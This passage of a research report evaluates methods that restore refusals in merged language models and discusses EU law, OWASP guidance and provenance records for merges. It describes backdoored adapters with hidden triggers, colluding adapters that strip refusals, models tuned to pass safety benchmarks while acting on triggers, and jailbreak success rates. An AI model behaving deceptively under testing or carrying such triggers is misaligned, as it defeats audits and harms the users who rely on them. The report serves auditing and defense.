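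| Models merged | Harmful responses, %: assistant alone | LED merge | School mathematics, %: assistant alone | Mathematics model alone | LED merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: assistant + math | 21.5 | 21.0 | 81.1 | 79.0 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3-8B: assistant + math + code | 21.5 | 20.8 | 81.1 | 79.0 | 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B: assistant + math | 54.8 | 16.0 | 50.2 | 75.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2-13B: assistant + math | 28.3 | 13.8 | 52.2 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
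| Llama-2-13B: assistant + math + code | 28.3 | 4.0 | 52.2 | 64.2 | 46.4 |

In every row, the merge answered fewer HarmBench requests than the assistant alone, and in most rows it answered far fewer than the Task Arithmetic merge of the same models. The merge of the Llama-3 assistant and the code model answered 14.8% of the harmful requests and passed 47.2% of a set of basic programming problems, compared with 33.6% for the code model.

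The merged model is much worse at mathematics. According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves 95% of utility, with a score of 52.4% on school mathematics as the example, but that is 66% of the mathematics model's 79.0%, as reported in the results section. The Llama-3 assistant alone scored 81.1%, so someone who wanted a safe model for school mathematics would have done much better to use it without merging.

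Two results make the safety gains hard to interpret. On Mistral, the lowest harmful response rate in a sweep of settings, 7.75%, came from keeping only the top 10% of the assistant's important weights, which is odd if the refusals come from the assistant's changes. A merge that has drifted toward its pretrained base and answers badly could produce the same rate. The rate also depends on the benchmark, as the three-way Llama-2 merge answered 4.0% of HarmBench but 17.1% of SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe requests.

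### What each method needs

The table lists what a developer needs for each method and one typical result per method. "Before" means the unrepaired model in the first three rows and the Task Arithmetic merge of the same parents in the last.

| Method | Aligned reference | Safety data | Gradients | Harmful responses, before → after | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with the original | The model from before fine-tuning | None | None | 38.9% → 4.1% (Llama-3, medical) | Medical score 0.571 → 0.574 |
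| SafeMERGE | Aligned and unaligned versions | Up to 2,500 examples | Only to train the safety adapter | 28.3% → 8.8% (Llama-3.1, math) | Mathematics 78.2% → 78.5% |
| MergeAlign | An aligned model from the same base | None | None | 32.2% → 0.3% (Llama-3, medical) | Medical average 61.4 → 61.3 |
| LED-Merging | An aligned parent and the base | Examples for locating weights | Yes, for every parent and the base | 32.0% → 20.8% (Llama-3, three models) | Mathematics 52.4%, against 79.0% for the math model |

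The harmful response rates come from four different test sets and should not be compared between rows.

Nobody seems to have tested whether repairing each model with SafeMERGE and then merging the repaired models preserves safety, and the similarity test doesn't guarantee that it does. Suppose matrices 1 and 3 in the earlier example were changes that two models made to the same matrix. Each passes with a similarity of 0.95, but their sum is (0, 0.6), which has no component along the safety direction. The stacked changes would therefore fail the same test.

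### Newer methods and an independent check

Most methods published since then also repair a single model. *EnchTable* (2025) extracts a safety vector from a model by distillation and merges it into a fine-tuned model while limiting interference with that model's task. It is one of the few methods tested against attacks, and it reports better results than earlier methods on both attacks and ordinary harmful requests.

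*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) merges a safety adapter with a user's adapter. It gives the user's skill priority by first removing the parts of the safety adapter that overlap with directions the user's adapter occupies. The merged model had a harmfulness score of 8.4 and task accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 18.0 and 63.3% for SafeLoRA. Some general merging methods reached slightly lower harmfulness scores but lost more accuracy. The user's adapter had also been trained with a procedure that limits how much harmful behavior it picks up, so the merging step alone doesn't account for the result.

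SubSafe-Merge, from Ma, Shi and colleagues, trims the other side. It compares an aligned model with a public "abliterated" copy of it to find the directions that carry refusals, then removes those directions from any task vector before merging:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, P_{\perp}\big(f(\tau_i)\big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a task vector, $f$ is the merging method's own transformation (such as TIES trimming), and $P_{\perp}$ deletes any component along the refusal directions. The base in this case is the aligned model. Merging an abliterated model into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the harmful response rate from 20% to 46%. With this deletion, the rate was 18%, and accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 80%.

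That test was nearly circular, because the abliterated model in the merge was made with the same recipe as the one used to define the refusal directions. A different uncensored model, made by further training, answered 63% of harmful requests by itself, but only 0.1% of its task vector lay in those directions. Merging it raised Qwen's rate to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge lowered that only to 45%, which the researchers report as a false negative. They also checked six public uncensored or abliterated versions of Qwen. Five answered between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, but only one of those five had a task vector almost entirely in the refusal directions.

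SubSafe-Merge also performed about as well as a modified version of SafeMERGE. The modified version sets a matrix's change to zero when too much of it lies in the refusal directions. The published SafeMERGE instead blends in a safety adapter when too little of the change lies in the alignment directions. The comparison therefore doesn't replicate SafeMERGE, and no independent group appears to have replicated it yet.

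The same benchmark's more important finding concerns how all these methods measure safety. The benchmark tested merges of aligned models with a mathematics adapter on 400 plain harmful requests, then on 50 of those requests reworded using several publicly known jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Aligned model | Alone, plain | Alone, jailbreaks | Merged, plain | Merged, jailbreaks |
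|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 76 | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 54 | 14 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 64 | 2 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Gemma looks like the safest choice on plain requests but is among the worst under jailbreaks. With only 50 jailbreak requests, each figure could be off by ten points or more, but that can't account for a gap between 14% and 60%. The unmerged models already had most of this weakness, so a repair that brings a model back to the level of its aligned original doesn't remove it. SubSafe-Merge restored Qwen's refusals of plain requests, but jailbreaks still succeeded 76% of the time, the same rate as on the original.

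### What a lower score is worth

None of the four main methods provides a bound on harmful behavior. SafeMERGE computes its similarity measure from the weights, and no theorem connects that measure to the share of harmful requests a model will answer. The evidence for the methods consists of scores on fixed sets of requests, most of them plainly worded. Farn and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both say they left out jailbreaks, reasonably, because they were studying accidental damage. Ma, Liu and colleagues warn that a deployed merge would need further safeguards against attacks.

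The main comparisons also don't count refusals of harmless requests, although a method that mixes in safety training could easily increase them. Nor do they test other safety skills, such as grading harm. Choudhary and colleagues found that their Gemma merges kept refusing but could no longer grade harm. They suggest trying LED-Merging on that problem, but nobody has reported doing so. None of the four test designs covers planted behaviors with a trigger.

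A developer could fairly answer that nobody has a bound for an ordinary fine-tuned model either. The practical choice is between a fine-tune that answers 28% of harmful requests and a repaired one that answers 9%, which is a good argument for using these methods. Merging with the original model is so simple that a developer who has just fine-tuned an aligned model has little reason not to try it, provided that someone measures refusals before choosing $\lambda$.

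The 9% result is a poor reason to skip auditing a merged model, because it came from testing one finished model and doesn't carry over to the next merge. Developers also tend to tune these settings on the same requests they later report, which makes the score look better than it would on new requests. In the jailbreak comparison above, a developer who relied on plain requests would have picked Gemma.

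The last test therefore needs new requests, including jailbreaks and harmless ones. Song and Zheng add that a merged model's safety may vary with the ability a task requires, so the harmful requests should range from easy to difficult. Tang and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average. Doing so would have exposed the categories of harm that merging with the original failed to improve. A developer who uses SafeMERGE has already generated and scored answers from several candidate merges to find a threshold, so one more round on the chosen model adds little work.

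## Who must test a merged model under current rules

Developers who merge models could run this last test themselves, but the law rarely requires it. The EU's detailed rules on modified models depend mainly on training compute, and merging uses almost none.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places most duties for AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when a person who changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. For models that can do many different tasks, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most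 advanced models. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For a standard language model with $P$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens, the Commission approximates the training compute as

$$C \approx 6\,P\,D$$

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), so the limit for modifying it is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the limit. Merging two fine-tunes involves no training and takes about six arithmetic steps per weight, or $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ in all, which is one five-trillionth of the limit.

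If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit becomes a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A merge stays far below those limits too. TNG built the first Chimera in less than an hour of processor time, so this criterion would not have made TNG a provider. Even if TNG were a provider, it would have until August 2027 to comply for both Chimeras with public weights, because they came out before August 2, 2025.

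The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a particular merge changed a model significantly. The loss of refusals in *Colluding LoRA*, for example, is a large change by any ordinary standard, but it is hard to fit into the Commission's categories. The model could presumably produce the refused answers all along, so its capabilities may not have changed, and systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats the figure more like a fixed cutoff, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above one third.

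An advantage of a compute limit is that people can check it in advance. Under a rule based on behavior, someone would have to test a merge to find out whether anyone has to test it. But the Commission justifies the limit by arguing that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly. That doesn't show that smaller modifications won't, and the merging experiments are strong evidence that they can.

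The guidelines also mention merging in an annex on estimating a model's cumulative compute. Cumulative compute above $10^{25}$ FLOP triggers a presumption of systemic risk. The estimate must include the compute used to train the combined weights. The annex doesn't specify whether pretraining shared by all the parents counts once or once per parent. If it counted once per parent, merging 14 fine-tunes of the model above would put the merged model over the threshold with no additional pretraining. Presumably the Commission means it to count once.

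The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission describes the one-third criterion as mainly forward-looking and may change it. In May 2026, its page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 version. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mostly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of such systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

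### Duties of developers, mergers and deployers

The table applies these rules to a merge that someone offers in the EU.

| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Must they test the merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a parent model | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | No |
| Developer of a parent with systemic risk | The same, plus evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Only a merge that it makes or commissions |
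| Merger below the one-third limit | None as a model provider | No |
| Merger above the limit | The same as a parent's developer, but only for the modification | Only if the original has systemic risk |
| Company that builds the merge into a high-risk system | Risk management, data governance, human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 |

The technical documentation must include how the provider tested the model and what the results were. The Act exempts most freely licensed open models from this requirement, but not those with systemic risk. As a result, developers often don't have to document the test results that would most help someone merging models. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

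The same merge can fall under different rules depending on who makes it. If a developer merges versions of its own model, the Commission treats the result as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a developer with a systemic-risk model must include the merge in its continuous risk assessment. If an outsider makes the same merge, the developer has no such duty, and the outsider is far below the threshold for one.

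Hobbyists may be outside the rules for a second reason. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. An individual who uploads a merge for fun could argue that this isn't commercial, but a consulting company like TNG would have a much weaker argument.

The deployer, the organization that uses an AI system in its work, is most likely to have a duty to test it. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring and education. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A company that adapts a merged chat model to rank job applicants would be responsible for the whole hiring system. Its duties would include risk management, which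 under Article 9 involves testing the system before its release. Testing only the parent models would not satisfy this requirement, because the company's system contains the merged model.

Most Annex III duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment moved them to December 2, 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) explains that the duties haven't changed. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI did take effect in August 2026, but an operator can meet it without testing refusals.

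As of December 2026, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test an ordinary community merge of models without systemic risk. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but these fines don't apply to someone who merges models and isn't a provider. The guidelines don't cover other EU law, including liability, so someone harmed by a merged model might still have a claim.

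### Security guidance on merges and adapters

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that people can exploit model merging to "bypass reviews". The document's scenarios include a supplier's compromised adapter that ends up in a merge on Hugging Face, and a model fine-tuned to score well on safety benchmarks while responding to very specific triggers. It also notes that model cards don't guarantee where a model came from.

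OWASP recommends "red teaming" a third-party model, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave, especially in the uses the company plans. It also recommends verifying files by signature and hash and keeping an inventory of components. The advice is good, but a company could follow it for each of two adapters and never test them together. The red-teaming advice is about choosing a third-party model, and no third party supplies a stack that the company assembles itself. OWASP could close this gap by adding a sentence that tells companies to repeat the tests on whatever they build from the parts.

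OWASP (2026) published the newer edition in August and kept supply chains on the list. SC Media reports that the entry covers adapters and model files as well as models and training data. The entry dropped from third to fourth place, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote by practitioners, and the rest comes from data on 6,639 classified incidents. The lower rank doesn't mean that merges have become safer, since the category is much broader than merging and behavior that nobody notices never enters an incident database.

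The 2026 list also maps its risks to two documents from NIST, the US standards agency: the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI. AI 600-1 includes poorly traceable third-party components among the risks of generative AI. Both documents are voluntary, so a US company does not break any rule by ignoring them when it merges models.

Practice lags behind the guidance. Red Hat (2026) writes that "nobody" virus-scans or signs adapter files as they would ordinary software. That is surely an exaggeration, and Red Hat sells a platform for running AI models, but its demonstration is useful. It reproduced an adapter with a hidden behavior for a Qwen model with half a billion weights. Training took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the file is 35 MB.

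### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and for passwords or access keys accidentally left in them. It also looks for dangerous code in pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens it. Many uploaders now use safetensors, which stores only numbers and can't run commands.

These scans protect the computer that loads the file. They don't send the model harmful requests, so they can't detect whether it has stopped refusing them. A merge whose parents have no malware will normally pass, and a colluding pair of adapters would pass for the same reason.

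OWASP cites a real example, PoisonGPT, in which researchers changed a model's weights directly so that it spread misinformation, then published it on Hugging Face. The platform's scans look for malicious code, and the model contained none, so OWASP's description of this as bypassing the platform's safety features slightly overstates what the scans cover. OWASP itself writes that inspecting a model's file without running it gives little assurance.

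Converting a model to another file format adds another gap, because a check of the original upload doesn't cover the converted copy. OWASP cites a published attack on a conversion service, and most downloads of the *Darwin Family* merges were of converted copies.

### The US accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Its commitments concern frontier systems and create no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

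The accord doesn't cover community merges. The people who make them did not sign it, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which made the base models for the Chimeras and the Qwen merges. Meta and Google, whose Llama and Gemma models people often merge, did sign, but a company's promise to audit its own frontier systems doesn't extend to what others do with weights it has released. The accord could cover a merge that a signatory makes itself and uses in a frontier product.

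### Records that make a merge traceable

Someone who wants to know whether an audit covers a particular merge needs three kinds of record. The simplest is a signed file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can then check who published the file and whether it has changed since. A signature is not evidence of good behavior, because a publisher can sign a merge that no longer refuses harmful requests.

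A bill of materials lists the components of a product. OWASP recommends one for AI systems and suggests its own CycloneDX format as a starting point, though it calls such lists for AI an emerging area. For a merged model, the list has to include the merge method and settings as well as the parent models, because the same two parents can produce a model that refuses most harmful requests or one that doesn't, depending on how they are merged.

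Declared parents are the most common but weakest record today. Uploaders can name them on a model's Hugging Face page, but they can also leave some out or name the wrong base, as with the mislabeled adapters. SC Media notes that nothing requires organizations to track or verify the adapters they load. Fitting the merged weights to the declared parents, as modelDNA does, can catch some false declarations.

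The following entry would identify an audited merge. The values are invented, and each hash stands for a full one of 64 characters.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hash a41c… |
| Parents | Medical fine-tune, hash 7be0…; coding fine-tune, hash 19d3… |
| Method | DARE, dropping 50% of entries; software version; bf16 |
| Coefficients | Medical 0.6, coding 0.4 |
| Random seed | 42 |
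| Hash of the result | e85f… |

The last line alone is enough to match an audit to a file. The other lines help people rebuild the merge and trace problems later. If someone discovers in 2027 that the coding fine-tune has a hidden trigger, anyone with a collection of these entries can search for 19d3… and find every merge that contains that fine-tune.

If a parent is a merge, it needs its own entry, and so on back to the base. A converted or quantized copy also needs one, because its hash differs from the original's and its behavior may differ too. The audit record should refer to the hash of the finished file. A service that combines adapters for each request never produces a finished file, so it needs the logs described earlier instead.

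### Merger, platform or deployer

Whoever merges the models is best placed to write this entry, because nobody else is certain to know the recipe. That person can also test the merged model once, with little compute, for everyone who later downloads it. Enforcement is difficult because many uploaders are anonymous hobbyists, and burdensome requirements might lead them to describe their merges as ordinary fine-tunes. Most would probably comply with a lighter requirement to declare the parent models and the recipe.

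A platform can test models at scale. If each automated audit takes one minute, as assumed earlier for adapter pairs, one machine would need about five and a half years to test the 2.96 million public models on Hugging Face, and a thousand machines would need two days. About 426,000 of those models have at least 200 downloads, and one machine could test these in about ten months. Very large models need far more hardware, but the compute required does not justify testing no models at all.

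Under the EU guidelines, the provider is the developer who uploads a model, not the platform that hosts it, so Hugging Face would have to test uploaded models voluntarily or under a new law. It would have to keep its test requests private and change them often, because people can tune a model to pass a public test. It also can't see the adapter stacks that users put together after downloading.

The deployer is the strongest candidate to run the final test. It knows which adapters it loads, at what coefficients, behind which filter and for which users, and it is usually a company that a regulator can find. The drawback is that if 500 companies use the same merge, they may run the same basic test 500 times, and small companies may run it badly. If whoever merged the model or the platform published a test result, each company could test only what it has changed, such as the chat template or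 an extra adapter.

The best arrangement is probably for whoever merges the models to declare the recipe, the platform to run a basic refusal test, and the deployer to test the finished system. The EU's high-risk rules will require that last test in a narrow set of uses. None of these duties would cover someone who stacks two adapters on a home computer, so a warning on the download page may be their only protection.
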